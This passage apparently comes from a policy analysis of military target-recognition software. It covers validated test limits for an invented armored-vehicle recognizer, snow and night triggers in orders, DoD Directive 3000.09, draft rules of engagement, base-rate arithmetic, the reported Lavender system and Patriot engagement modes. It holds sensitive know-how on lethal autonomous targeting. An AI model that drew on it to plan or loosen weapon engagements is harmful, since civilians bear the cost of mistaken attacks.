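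- **Out of limits.** At least one condition is outside the table. The planner would see: "Snow on the ground. Version 2.1 is untested in snow. Identify targets by other means."
- **Unknown.** No condition is known to be outside the table, but at least one value is missing or too old. The planner would see: "The last snow observation is four days old. Get a new one."

"Unknown" here means that the plan's conditions are unknown, not the recognizer's performance. If the forecast is for snow, the result is "out of limits", even though nobody knows how well the recognizer would work in snow. The planner then needs a different weapon or means of identification. If the result is "unknown" because an observation is old, the planner may only need to make a phone call.

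The software must compare combinations of fields. For example, the table includes both a range of 1,500 meters and night, but testers never tried 1,500 meters at night. The software must also check the whole flight. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) proposed risk checklists for commanders and warned that a mission's length or extent could invalidate an assessment made beforehand. A drone that takes off an hour before sunset and searches for three hours needs the night rules for most of its flight. The planner could shorten the search, or a commander could set a time window in the order.

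If the table uses the sun's elevation, it can also mark dawn and dusk as untested, for example when the test logs contain no trials with the sun within 5 degrees of the horizon.

The row for other vehicles is the hardest to use. Testers used only trucks, so a strict check would put any road with buses or tractors, and so most roads, out of limits. A more practical option would be for this row to add a reminder that buses are untested and that the operator must check the image. That is a compromise, because the software would mark a plan "in limits" despite a known gap in the tests.

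### Blocking, warning or referring

When a plan falls outside the targeting model's validated limits, or the software cannot determine whether it does, the software could block the plan, warn the planner and record any override, or refer the plan to a higher commander. These three designs can fail in different ways.

| Situation | Block | Warn and record | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast wrongly predicts snow | The unit can't use the recognizer on a suitable day | The planner can override it after checking a newer report | The mission waits for an answer |
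| Snow falls after an old forecast of clear weather | No block if the software ignores the forecast's age | No warning, for the same reason | No referral, for the same reason |
| A field is empty | The planner may enter a guess to get past the block | The planner may override without finding the value | The commander may know no more than the planner |
| The same alarm appears every day | Staff may start planning outside the software | Overriding may become a habit | The commander may approve without reading |

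A strict block based on weather forecasts would stop some missions that could have gone ahead. A declassified account on GulfLINK (1996) reports that forecasts were right for 81 of 90 reconnaissance missions in February 1991. Five of the nine wrong forecasts led to the cancellation of missions that could have flown, about 6% of the total. The 557th Weather Wing's *Combat weather teams key in mission planning* reports that forecasters supporting strike aircraft early in the war in Afghanistan were also right 90% of the time. Modern forecasts may be better, but they will still sometimes miss snow or predict snow that doesn't come.

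Missing data could cause more alarms than snow does. Suppose five of the table's fields depend on reports from elsewhere, and each field is missing or too old in 5% of plans. If the gaps are independent, about 23% of plans (1 − 0.95⁵) will have at least one. A planner who gets alarms that often, mostly because somebody has not updated a file, will probably stop reading them carefully.

The software can reduce this by fetching data automatically and rerunning the check when the crew loads the mission. Crews already do something similar by hand. In the Navy training slides *Joint Mission Planning System and Low Level Navigation*, Flood (2021) has them check that the flight information database is current before they create a route. The second check would also catch a recognizer updated to version 2.2 after the planner finished.

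Different rows of the table call for different designs. A block is reasonable for a wrong version or an expired table, because the software can detect both reliably. The planner can then switch versions, ask for a new table or plan without the recognizer. A warning suits missing data, provided the planner must give a reason for any override and somebody reviews the reasons. If most overrides concern the same late snow report, the unit should fix the delay. Referral suits the snow limit, because the draft limitation in the manual already lets a colonel waive the rule for one mission. The software could send the colonel the forecast, the relevant row of the table and the planner's reason for needing the recognizer.

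In every case, the software should restrict reliance on the recognizer, as the draft limitation does, without restricting the flight. Blocking the whole mission would give planners a good reason to avoid the software.

A plan that passes the check can mislead people too. The invented recognizer is within its limits on a clear night, yet it wrongly declares about one truck in 11 to be a target. A commander who sees only a green mark may think that the attack is safe or that the rules of engagement allow it. The software should replace the mark with the error rates and the required action, and keep them with the plan when staff send it to the commander.

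## Drawing areas and time windows in orders

After a plan passes the software's checks, the staff still has to write it as an order. Orders have long limited weapons by place and time, so a staff could try to keep a recognizer within its validated conditions by setting a boundary on the map and a start and end time. This works well for daylight and terrain, which planners know in advance, but badly for snow, traffic and camouflage, which can change inside the boundary while the order is in force.

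### What the existing measures do

Staffs call these boundaries, zones, routes and time windows "control measures". Most of them keep friendly forces from hitting one another or let units fire without asking permission each time. The first two columns of the table follow *JP 3-52*, the 2014 edition of US joint doctrine on airspace control. The last column applies those definitions to a recognizer.

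| Measure | Purpose | Possible use for a recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Lets forces attack surface targets in an area without further coordination with the commander who set it up | Confines the search to tested terrain, but removes a conversation in which somebody might mention snow |
| No-fire area | Prohibits fire and its effects, with exceptions for approved missions and for defense against an enemy inside | Keeps the weapon away from a place such as a bus depot |
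| Restrictive fire area | Imposes specific restrictions, which units may exceed only after coordinating with the headquarters that set them | Can include "no attacks based on declarations in snow" |
| Restricted operations zone | Reserves airspace for one activity, such as drone flights | Keeps other aircraft away from the drone, but has no effect on trucks below |
| Air corridor | Gives friendly aircraft a route on which friendly forces should not fire at them | Gives an air defense crew a reason to doubt a "missile" label on an object in the corridor |

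Kill boxes are an example of areas drawn for purposes that have little to do with where a targeting model is valid. Fillman and DeFore (2022) write in *Kill Box Update 2022* that planners in South Korea and West Germany invented them in the late 1970s as a grid for controlling airspace quickly. In the 1991 Gulf War they served mainly to separate and control aircraft, according to an article from the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes tactics manuals for all the US services. Those boxes were about 30 nautical miles long and slightly narrower. At 48 degrees north, a box on the same grid would measure about 56 by 37 kilometers, so it could easily be snowing at one end and dry at the other.

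The restrictive fire area suits a recognizer best because it can include a condition as well as a boundary. Adding a sentence to this existing measure is more practical than waiting for a new one made for the purpose, which could take a long time. Fillman and DeFore describe how the main US system for writing airspace orders remained tied to a message format from 2004. Manuals published in 2014 and 2018 gave instructions for kill boxes that the system could not put into an order, and nobody noticed until 2020. The sample message in *JP 3-52* has fields for location, altitude, times and comments. The snow rule would have to go in the comments, where people can read it but software probably won't act on it.

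### What Directive 3000.09 adds

Directive 3000.09 requires the weapon itself to stay within limits on time and area. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

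*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares this wording with the 2012 version, which Scharre helped draft. The older text limited only time, while the 2023 revision added geography and left room for other constraints. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and place. The revision also softened the standard of proof, from measures that "ensure" this behavior to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own announcement, describes the core of the directive as unchanged. That is reasonable, since a drone's fuel already limits its time and range. The geographic limit still matters because it has to match the area the commander intends, which may be much smaller than the area the drone can reach.

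The word "environmental" could cover snow, but the directive ties the constraint to intentions, not to test results. A commander who does not know that the recognizer is untested in snow will have no intention about snow, so a weapon that attacks in a snowstorm could satisfy the wording. The weapon also has to detect when it reaches a limit. A clock and a navigation receiver are enough for time and area, but for snow it would need a sensor and software that recognizes snow, which testers would also have to test.

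The directive's separate duty to monitor the operational environment could lead to new tests after a winter of bad results, but it won't immediately stop a drone.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rapidly updating the directive, which he said ensures geographic limits and the ability to terminate, among other things. An update could keep both and still drop the environmental constraints, which matter more for a recognizer's validity.

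### When place and time match the tests

Place and time are good substitutes for conditions that are stable and mapped. Planners can calculate sunrise years ahead and draw a box that stops at the edge of a forest. If testers tried the recognizer in open desert, a box in the same kind of desert keeps the terrain within the validated conditions.

A small area and a short time window can also reduce reliance on the recognizer. The directive treats certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If only tanks are in view, the rate at which the seeker mistakes trucks for tanks hardly matters.

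This approach fails when the targets move. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 40 kilometers per hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere within roughly 560 square kilometers. Just Security raises the question of whether the commander's original decision still covers a search for single tanks, even inside a fixed boundary. The drones also have to tell the tanks from everything else on the roads in that area.

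Conditions inside a box can also change while its targets stay where they are. A road that was empty in the morning may fill with buses if a nearby town evacuates, and the tests of the invented recognizer included no buses. The enemy may cover its tanks with a new kind of netting. It may also learn the time window and move its tanks at other times, which makes the recognizer less useful but doesn't endanger anyone on the road.

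### A window from 0600 to 1800 in December

Suppose that a brigade at 48 degrees north lets drones with the invented recognizer search a box from 0600 to 1800 in late December, and that its staff used the daytime error rates to plan the search. The sun is then overhead at about 23.4 degrees south, and the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the length of the day is:

(2 ÷ 15) × arccos(tan 48° × tan 23.4°) ≈ 8.2 hours

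The atmosphere bends sunlight, which adds about 12 minutes. Without that correction, and if the sun is highest at noon by the brigade's clocks, daylight runs from about 0755 to 1605. The other three hours and 50 minutes of the window are outside the day-tested condition. If trucks come into view at a steady rate, the false declaration rate over the whole window is:

(8.2 × 2% + 3.8 × 9%) ÷ 12 ≈ 4.2%

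This is more than twice the daytime figure, and about two-thirds of the mistakes happen in the dark third of the window.

The problem is worse if the testers never tried the recognizer with the sun within 5 degrees of the horizon. The winter sun rises and sets at a shallow angle at this latitude, so it stays that low for about two and a half hours of the window.

| Sun's position | Local time | Total | Without snow | With snow |
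|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5° above the horizon | 0834 to 1526 | 6 h 52 min | 2% of trucks wrongly declared | Untested |
| Within 5° of the horizon | 0719 to 0834 and 1526 to 1641 | 2 h 30 min | Untested | Untested |
| More than 5° below the horizon | 0600 to 0719 and 1641 to 1800 | 2 h 38 min | 9% of trucks wrongly declared | Untested |

A staff could make this mistake by reusing an order from late September, when 0600 to 1800 matches daylight almost exactly. An order that says "sunrise to sunset" stays correct as the days get shorter, although somebody still has to work out the times. Time zones can also cause errors, because US airspace messages normally give times in Zulu, or Coordinated Universal Time. If the brigade is two hours ahead of Zulu and an officer types the local times "0800 to 1600" without converting them, the window becomes 1000 to 1800 local time and ends nearly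 two hours after sunset.

The last column of the table shows that the model is untested in snow at all hours, so the order needs a condition on snow as well as a time window.

### Adding a trigger to the order

Under a condition-based trigger, units start or stop an activity when a particular event occurs. Control measures already allow for this to some extent. The current kill box manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so the description here relies on FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025), a guide on a flight-simulation hobby site. According to that guide, planners can prepare an "on-order" kill box with no start time and activate it when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a target. They can also close an open box. A snow trigger would work the same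 way, with the weather as the event.

The obvious wording is "suspend if snow covers the ground", but it is too loose. It leaves out falling snow, and a crew could argue that a few white patches don't "cover" anything. The trigger should be any snow, as on the crew's card. For one day, the order might read:

> **Area GRANITE, 22 December, 0800 to 1600 local time.** Drones with version 2.1 of the armored-vehicle recognizer may search this area. Operators must check the image before attacking any declared target.  
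> **Suspend** attacks that rely on declarations if snow is falling or lying anywhere in the area. An operator who sees snow must stop these attacks at once, then report the snow.  
> **Observers.** The reconnaissance platoon must report whether there is snow at 0730 and every 30 minutes after that. If a report is 10 minutes late, the brigade watch officer must suspend these attacks.  
> **Drones in flight.** When the watch officer sends the code word ANVIL, operators must switch to observation only and acknowledge. A drone that loses its link must not attack.  
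> **Resume** only when the watch officer has a new report of no snow in the whole area and tells each operator.

The order names an observer because operators see only what is in front of their own cameras, and each might assume somebody else is watching the weather. Anyone who sees snow can stop attacks, but only one officer can restart them. A missing report also suspends permission to attack, so the permission doesn't stay in force if a radio breaks.

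The message has to go by radio because written orders are too slow. Fillman and DeFore report that staffs have updated airspace orders up to 12 times a day in the opening phase of large wars, which is only once every two hours. A test in 2021 confirmed that staffs have to track by hand whether each kill box is open. One headquarters could therefore mark a box as suspended while another still shows it as open, so the draft requires every operator to acknowledge the message.

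### Reaching a weapon already in flight

If snow starts just after a report, the platoon may not report it for another 30 minutes. If the watch officer then needs five minutes to send the code word, drones could keep attacking for 35 minutes in untested conditions, unless an operator notices the snow sooner. A broken link does not lengthen this delay, because an operator has to check every image before an attack.

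The delay could be longer for a weapon that selects its own targets. Its designers could make the permission to attack expire unless headquarters renews it, for example every 10 minutes. The longest delay would then be about 45 minutes, even if the weapon lost its link just before the suspension. This proposal would extend an existing practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports that some autonomous weapons already deactivate, cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations that their programming doesn't allow. However, an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming its link for 10 minutes. With a longer interval, the enemy would have to jam the link for longer, but the weapon could also attack in snow for longer.

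If a weapon has no link, a suspension can't reach it, so its only limits are those set before launch. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle over a designated area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars. Darkness and snow may not much affect a weapon that looks for radars, but a drone with the invented recognizer and the same endurance could take off at sunrise in late December and still be searching after dark.

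### The case for short and small

In a report from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon becomes less predictable the longer it operates and the farther it can move, because it covers more ground and the situation has more time to change. Civilians may enter the area, or soldiers may surrender. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want strict limits on how long a weapon operates and, if it moves, on the area it covers. They think these limits may not be enough by themselves. A weapon that operates for a long time would need further restrictions, such as a narrow set of targets, fail-safes and measures to keep civilians away. They found no single combination of limits that would suit every situation.

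A shorter search gives the recognizer fewer chances to make a mistake, even when nothing changes. Suppose 10 trucks an hour come into view by day and the recognizer's mistakes are independent. The chance that it wrongly declares at least one truck a target is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in one hour and 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80% in eight. The operator should catch many of these mistakes, but will have more to catch in a longer search.

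Some governments and lawyers would put less weight on limits at the moment of use. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, Britain argued that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards across a weapon's development and use. Boulanin and colleagues agree that safeguards belong at every stage, but insist that earlier ones can't replace control at the point of use. The snow example supports them, because testers and lawyers can establish months ahead that the recognizer is untested in snow, but only someone watching on the day can tell whether it is snowing.

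Jensen goes further, arguing that the law of armed conflict requires a particular analysis before an attack but doesn't require a human to do it. Future weapons might do it as well as people or better. If so, a short time window would matter less for a weapon that could reliably detect unfamiliar conditions and stop. Its developers would first have to show that it could do this in conditions they hadn't planned for, which is difficult to test.

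The practical military objection is that short windows and small areas give up much of what these weapons are for. A loitering weapon is useful because it can wait for a target to appear, and tanks can drive out of a small area. The directive states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A brigade that needs eight hours of coverage could compromise by sending eight drones for an hour each and checking for snow before every launch. This would need more drones and might leave gaps between flights. The expected number of wrongly declared trucks would still be 1.6, but the brigade would never launch a drone on an eight-hour-old snow report.

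## Turning error rates into permissions in rules of engagement

The order for Area GRANITE set where and when drones could search. The rules of engagement, which are mostly short permissions and prohibitions from a higher headquarters, determine whether an operator may then attack a vehicle that the recognizer has declared. Somebody therefore has to turn a table of error rates into a yes or a no, which takes more information than the table contains.

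### How staffs draft and issue a rule

Armed forces generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations, which makes them hard to discuss with other countries. To give countries something they could share, Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, published an unclassified menu of numbered rules. Many have blanks marked "SPECIFY" for an area, a weapon or a group of people. The handbook's procedure runs roughly like this:

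1. A planning cell of operations staff, lawyers and policy advisers analyzes the mission and lists its tasks.
2. The cell chooses rules from the menu, starting with the compulsory ones. If the menu lacks a rule, the cell writes one under a spare number.
3. The cell decides which rules a senior commander should "retain". A retained rule stays dormant until that commander activates it.
4. The cell compares the rules with the tasks, fixes any shortfall and asks for approval.
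5. Higher headquarters authorizes or refuses the rules by message. The commander below then issues an implementing message, which may add restrictions.

Any commander in the chain can later request a change. In the handbook's example, a naval commander enforcing sanctions asks for two new rules. Headquarters allows force against anyone interfering with the mission but refuses entry into a neighbor's territorial sea, because diplomats are still working on the problem. The sample reply contains an error. Its first paragraph authorizes rule 20 C, which was already in force, and its second lists 20 D, the rule the commander had requested. The error went uncorrected through three years of drafting and testing, so a staff copying a snow limit at night could easily make a similar one.

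The comparison in step 4 checks whether the rules let the force do its job, but no step compares the rules with test results. The format requires a request to explain what will happen if headquarters refuses it, but not what could go wrong if headquarters agrees. An officer who knew about the missing snow trials could still mention them in the background paragraph or the remarks.

Other parts of the procedure suit a recognizer well. Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest message. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but can't loosen them. A brigade that learns about the gap in the tests can therefore forbid its troops to rely on the recognizer in snow without waiting for approval.

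The American system has a similar hierarchy. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules, and commanders at every level write mission rules that comply with those of their seniors. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for military lawyers, described the June 2005 standing rules as still current. Directive 3000.09, reproduced with commentary by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

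### Where a recognizer fits in the handbooks

The Sanremo handbook has no rules for autonomous weapons. The closest are its rules for land and naval mines, which also attack without an operator's decision at that moment. These rules restrict mines by type, area and circumstances, but none covers how often a mine destroys the wrong vehicle. The US Naval War College's *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has much the same purpose. Its abstract doesn't mention autonomous weapons, but it is only two sentences long and so unlikely to list individual rules.

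A recognizer's limits would fit best in Series 31, on identifying targets. Rule 31 A requires identification "by visual means", which includes binoculars and periscopes. Rule 31 C lets the drafter require a certain number or combination of means from a list that includes thermal imaging, electro-optical sensors and data link information. Rule 31 D prohibits using information from a specified source, so a drafter could use it to exclude the recognizer in snow.

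The list in 31 C names sensors but does not specify who or what interprets the image. A rule that allows identification by thermal imaging could therefore cover a recognizer running on an infrared camera, even if the drafter was thinking of a person looking at a screen. A rule that requires two means of identification could be just as weak, because one recognizer's declaration might reach an operator both as a box on a thermal image and as a tank symbol over the data link. The operator would then appear to have two sources.

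A drafter could also leave out Series 31, the rules on identification. Cole and colleagues make rules on attacking military objectives and on neutrals compulsory in armed conflict, but not Series 31. They recommend it for air operations and leave it off their list for land operations, although they say in a note elsewhere that drafters should consider it alongside the rules on attack. Their model targeting checklist has 11 steps, which cover matters such as no-strike lists and civilian harm, but none covers how sure the attacker is that the target has been correctly identified.

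Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defense ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the classic system of rules of engagement (ROE) can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually need rules written for specific weapons rather than for operators. Tobias Vestner goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that the rules set where and for which tasks operators may use an AI system, and the form of human control in each situation. The rules might also require operators to refer a decision to higher command in situations for which the system had not been tested.

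That would turn a validity limit into a rule, but it works only if the operator can tell that a situation is untested, so the operator would still need the card or something like it. A drafter also cannot take a limit from a treaty, since UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that states have not agreed on which uses of lethal autonomous weapons to prohibit.

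### Why the rules are permissions and prohibitions

Rules of engagement let political leaders and senior commanders control the use of force when they are not there to direct it. A permission settles in advance who may fire at what, and an investigator can later check whether anyone exceeded it. An error rate neither settles who may fire nor gives the investigator a limit to check against. If a headquarters told an operator only that the recognizer wrongly declares 9% of trucks at night, the operator would have to decide alone whether that was acceptable, and another operator might decide differently.

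The form of rules of engagement also limits how detailed they can be. Cole and colleagues call for succinct, unambiguous rules that exclude tactical instructions. According to Boddens Hosang, even the more detailed directives regulate the use or effects of a weapon without explaining how to operate it. But short rules can still include conditions, such as snow. NATO defines rules of engagement as directives on the "circumstances, conditions, degree, and manner" in which forces may use force.

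Artillery rules offer a precedent for tying permission to the quality of information. The Sanremo handbook allows indirect fire when an observer can see where the shells land, unless a rule restricts it. When nobody can see where they land, the unit may not fire unless a rule allows it. A drafter could treat a recognizer the same way, permitting its use by default within its validated conditions and prohibiting it by default outside them.

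### How often a declaration is right

Even within the validated conditions, a drafter can't base permissions on the test results alone. The testers measured how often the recognizer declares each type of vehicle to be armored. An operator needs to know how likely it is that a vehicle declared armored is armored, which also depends on how many trucks are in the area relative to armored vehicles.

Suppose an area has one armored vehicle for every 20 trucks and the drone is equally likely to examine each vehicle. For every 100 armored vehicles it examines, it will examine about 2,000 trucks.

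By day, the recognizer declares 95% of the armored vehicles and 2% of the trucks:

Armored vehicles declared: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Trucks declared: 2,000 × 0.02 = 40

Share of declarations that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 40) ≈ 70%

At night, the model declares 90 armored vehicles and 180 trucks (9% of 2,000), so only 90 of its 270 declarations (33%) are correct. If there were as many armored vehicles as trucks, 98% of declarations would be correct by day and 91% at night.

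This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which has a simpler form for odds:

odds after a declaration = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false declaration rate)

A declaration multiplies the odds by 47.5 (95 ÷ 2) during the day and by 10 (90 ÷ 9) at night. Odds of 1 to 20 therefore become 47.5 to 20 during the day and 10 to 20 at night.

| Trucks per armored vehicle | Declarations that are right, day | Declarations that are right, night |
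|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 91% |
| 5 | 90% | 67% |
| 20 | 70% | 33% |
| 100 | 32% | 9% |

The test report could obscure this even if every number in it were correct. The daytime trials used 400 armored vehicles and 600 trucks, so 380 of 392 declarations were right, or 97%. The testers chose those proportions, probably to measure both rates well, but an ordinary road has far more trucks than tanks. The imbalance between non-targets and targets can be extreme, as in 2003, when coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. A drafter who saw the 97% figure in a summary might mistakenly think that a flat permission was safe.

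The small number of trucks in the night trials adds to the uncertainty. The actual rate of false declarations could be anywhere from 4.2 to 16.4%, so with 20 trucks per armored vehicle, between about 22 and 52% of declarations could be correct. Testing can't establish how many trucks are in the area, so the drafter has to get that estimate from intelligence staff. If the drone is sent, based on their reports, to a wood where a tank company is hiding, its declarations are much more likely to be correct than on the main road nearby.

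The mix of vehicles also changes as the fighting goes on. If the drones destroy half the armored vehicles and spare the trucks, the ratio becomes 1 to 40, and the share of daytime declarations that are correct falls from 70 to 54%, although the recognizer's error rates haven't changed. A permission based on the morning's ratio should therefore expire or come up for review, even if the weather stays clear.

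### What positive identification demands

Many rules of engagement require positive identification before an attack. The card that US land forces carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. Additional Protocol I uses different wording, requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

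No armed force appears to have published a percentage for reasonable certainty. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, a stricter standard that also has no public number. It would be hard to call 33% reasonable certainty, since most of the attacks would hit trucks, but officers could disagree in good faith about 70%.

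A number would make the standard more consistent and make explicit the error rate a commander is accepting. A commander who permits attacks whenever a declaration is at least 90% likely to be right accepts up to one wrong attack for every nine right ones. Someone with the authority to weigh civilian lives against military need should make that choice, and a programmer setting the recognizer's threshold lacks that authority.

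But the duty to verify doesn't stop at any particular percentage. If an operator is 90% sure and could be 99% sure after ten seconds with another camera, the operator should take the ten seconds. Under a 90% rule, a unit might stop looking as soon as it reached 90%. The operator also can't calculate the percentage during an attack, because it depends on a count of trucks that nobody has. The percentage is more useful to the staff drafting the rules. They can estimate the likely mix of vehicles, work out how often attacks would be right under each draft and reject drafts that fall below the standard.

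### Lavender and the 90% figure

In one reported case, a measured accuracy led almost directly to a permission. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that suggested people in Gaza as targets. According to six Israeli intelligence officers the magazine interviewed, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it about 90% accurate at identifying links to Hamas. The army then authorized Lavender's sweeping use, they said. Sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

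The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. The two accounts differ mainly on how much checking took place between a name appearing on the list and a strike, and public evidence doesn't settle that.

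If the sources are right, the 90% differs in kind from the figures in the recognizer's test report. The staff sampled people whom the system had already marked, so they measured how often a mark was right. That method accounts for the base rate, and in this respect the 90% was a better basis for a permission than a false declaration rate. However, about one marked person in ten had no such link, and the reported permission had no condition that would have helped officers identify them.

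An average can also hide large differences within a list. Suppose a system ranks 20,000 people and classifies 96% of the first 10,000 correctly and 84% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but attacks on people from the second half of the list would be mistaken four times as often as attacks on people from the first. If commanders later lowered the threshold to get more names, the error rate among the new names would probably be higher still, and the old sample would contain no information about them. A permission based on a sample should therefore cover only the population the staff sampled and the threshold they used.

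The sample's result also depended on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas and on the intelligence they used to decide. A link doesn't necessarily make somebody a lawful target. If the checkers used some of the same data as the system, they could have repeated its mistakes. Testers of the invented recognizer can check its answers more easily, because they can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it's a truck.

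### Three rules for the invented recognizer

The next three drafts use spare numbers in Series 31. Each assumes that another rule already permits attacks on enemy armored vehicles in the area.

> **31 G. Flat permission.** Identification of a target by the armored-vehicle recognizer is permitted.

> **31 H. Permission with conditions.** Identification of a target by version 2.1 of the armored-vehicle recognizer is permitted until 30 June 2027 if no snow is falling or on the ground in view, and:  
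> a. by day, the operator has checked the image;  
> b. at night, the operator has checked the image and a second sensor has confirmed the target.

> **31 I. Second source outside the limits.** The operator may use the armored-vehicle recognizer to identify a target when within the limits on the recognizer's current card and following the steps on that card. Outside those limits, or if the operator cannot tell whether they apply, a source that does not use the recognizer must identify the target.

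| | 31 G | 31 H | 31 I |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from the tests | Nothing | The snow limit, the difference between day and night, the version and the expiry date | The fact that there are limits, and where to find them |
| What it loses | Every condition and rate | The rates and the reasons for the conditions | Nearly everything, if the card is missing or out of date |
| What a tired operator must do at 4 a.m. | Accept the declaration | Check for snow, the version and the date, then the image, then a second sensor | Read the card, or find another source if in doubt |
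| What happens when version 2.2 arrives | The permission covers it at once | The permission doesn't cover it until headquarters sends a new message | The permission covers it only once a new card arrives |

With 20 trucks per armored vehicle, two in three of the night attacks permitted by 31 G would be wrong. The conditions in 31 H can raise the share of correct attacks. If the operator's image check by day catches 80% of the trucks wrongly declared to be armored vehicles and rejects 5% of the real armored vehicles, the share rises from 70 to 92%. If the second sensor at night confirms 90% of the armored vehicles and 5% of the wrongly declared trucks, the share rises from 33 to 90% before the operator looks at the image.

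Those gains depend on the second source making different mistakes. Another infrared camera may confuse the same hot truck with a tank, and an intelligence report of "a tank on the bridge" may itself have come from the recognizer. 31 I deals with the second case, at least on paper, by requiring a source that does not use the recognizer. Under 31 H, an operator could confirm a declaration with another drone running version 2.1, so the drafter should add the same requirement there.

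Both conditional drafts also need an amplification (the handbook's term for a line of extra guidance under a rule) stating that a declaration by the recognizer does not count as thermal imaging or data link information. Otherwise an operator could rely on the declaration in snow under a more general rule such as 31 C.

None of the three would necessarily apply in self-defense. The handbook's model cards for soldiers begin by stating that nothing in the rules limits the right of self-defense, and only the handbook's self-defense series of rules can restrict it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense, so a rule like 31 I might not have stopped them. The exception matters less for a drone searching for tanks, because an operator far from the fighting is seldom under attack, though troops on the ground who call for the drone's help may well be.

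### The case for simple rules

Rule 31 H keeps the most information from the tests but also gives the operator the most work. Suppose 10 armored vehicles and 200 trucks come into view in one night. For simplicity, this example leaves out the image check.

| At night | Armored vehicles attacked | Trucks attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 31 G | 9 | 18 |
| 31 H, operator always uses the second sensor | 8.1 | 0.9 |
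| 31 H, operator skips it for one declaration in three | 8.4 | 6.6 |

An operator who follows the rule only two times out of three loses much of its benefit, and mistaken attacks rise about sevenfold. The headquarters may not notice, because its written rule is still careful. People under stress forget long instructions. Cole and colleagues want soldiers' cards to be concise and warn that they are no substitute for training. A rule with fewer steps is easier to drill until operators follow it without thinking, and easier to explain to a unit that arrives mid-operation. It's also faster to apply, which matters if the tanks are moving toward friendly troops.

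These are good reasons to keep the rule short, but they don't favor 31 G in particular. "Never attack on a declaration alone" is just as short and much safer. By day it would add little work, since the operator has to look at the image anyway. At night and in snow it is too loose, because an operator could comply by glancing at a blurred image.

Rule 31 I is a reasonable compromise if the card is short and arrives with the software. An operator who forgets the details can still follow one instruction, to find another source when in doubt. The rule's weakness is that a confident operator may not feel any doubt.

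The staff could take over more of the work by making the permission a retained rule, which Cole and colleagues already allow a commander to activate for a set time, place or mission. The operator's standing instruction would be to identify every target without the recognizer. Once the staff had checked the light, the snow, the software version and the likely number of trucks, a commander would activate the permission to rely on the recognizer for a particular area and period. The operator would need to know only whether the permission was active and which check went with it.

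This would make the recognizer less useful, because a busy headquarters might forget to activate the permission on a clear afternoon. Forgetting to cancel it when snow starts would be worse. The permission should therefore expire automatically at the end of each period, and operators should stop relying on it as soon as they see snow, as in the order for Area GRANITE.

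## Deciding who may authorize automatic engagement

Under the draft rules for the invented recognizer, a commander could activate the permission to rely on it, but an operator still decided on each attack. In an automatic engagement mode, the weapon fires on anything that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it. Air defenses have had such modes since the 1980s, and armed forces have detailed rules on who may authorize fire. Those rules depend mostly on the threat and the time available, and very little on where testers measured the software's performance.

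### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

In a manual mode, operators choose and engage targets mostly by themselves. In a semi-automatic mode, the software prepares the engagement, but an operator must authorize it before anything fires. Patriot has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explained that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army's early guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, Scud missiles came too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. In that mode, operators have few opportunities to influence an engagement.

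Close-in guns leave even less time to decide. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles and bases from rockets and shells, can search, track and fire by itself. The U.S. Army (2020) explains in its air defense manual that units defending against rockets can't wait for approval from several headquarters, so commanders delegate the decision to the lowest level that the rules of engagement allow.

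### Hold, tight and free

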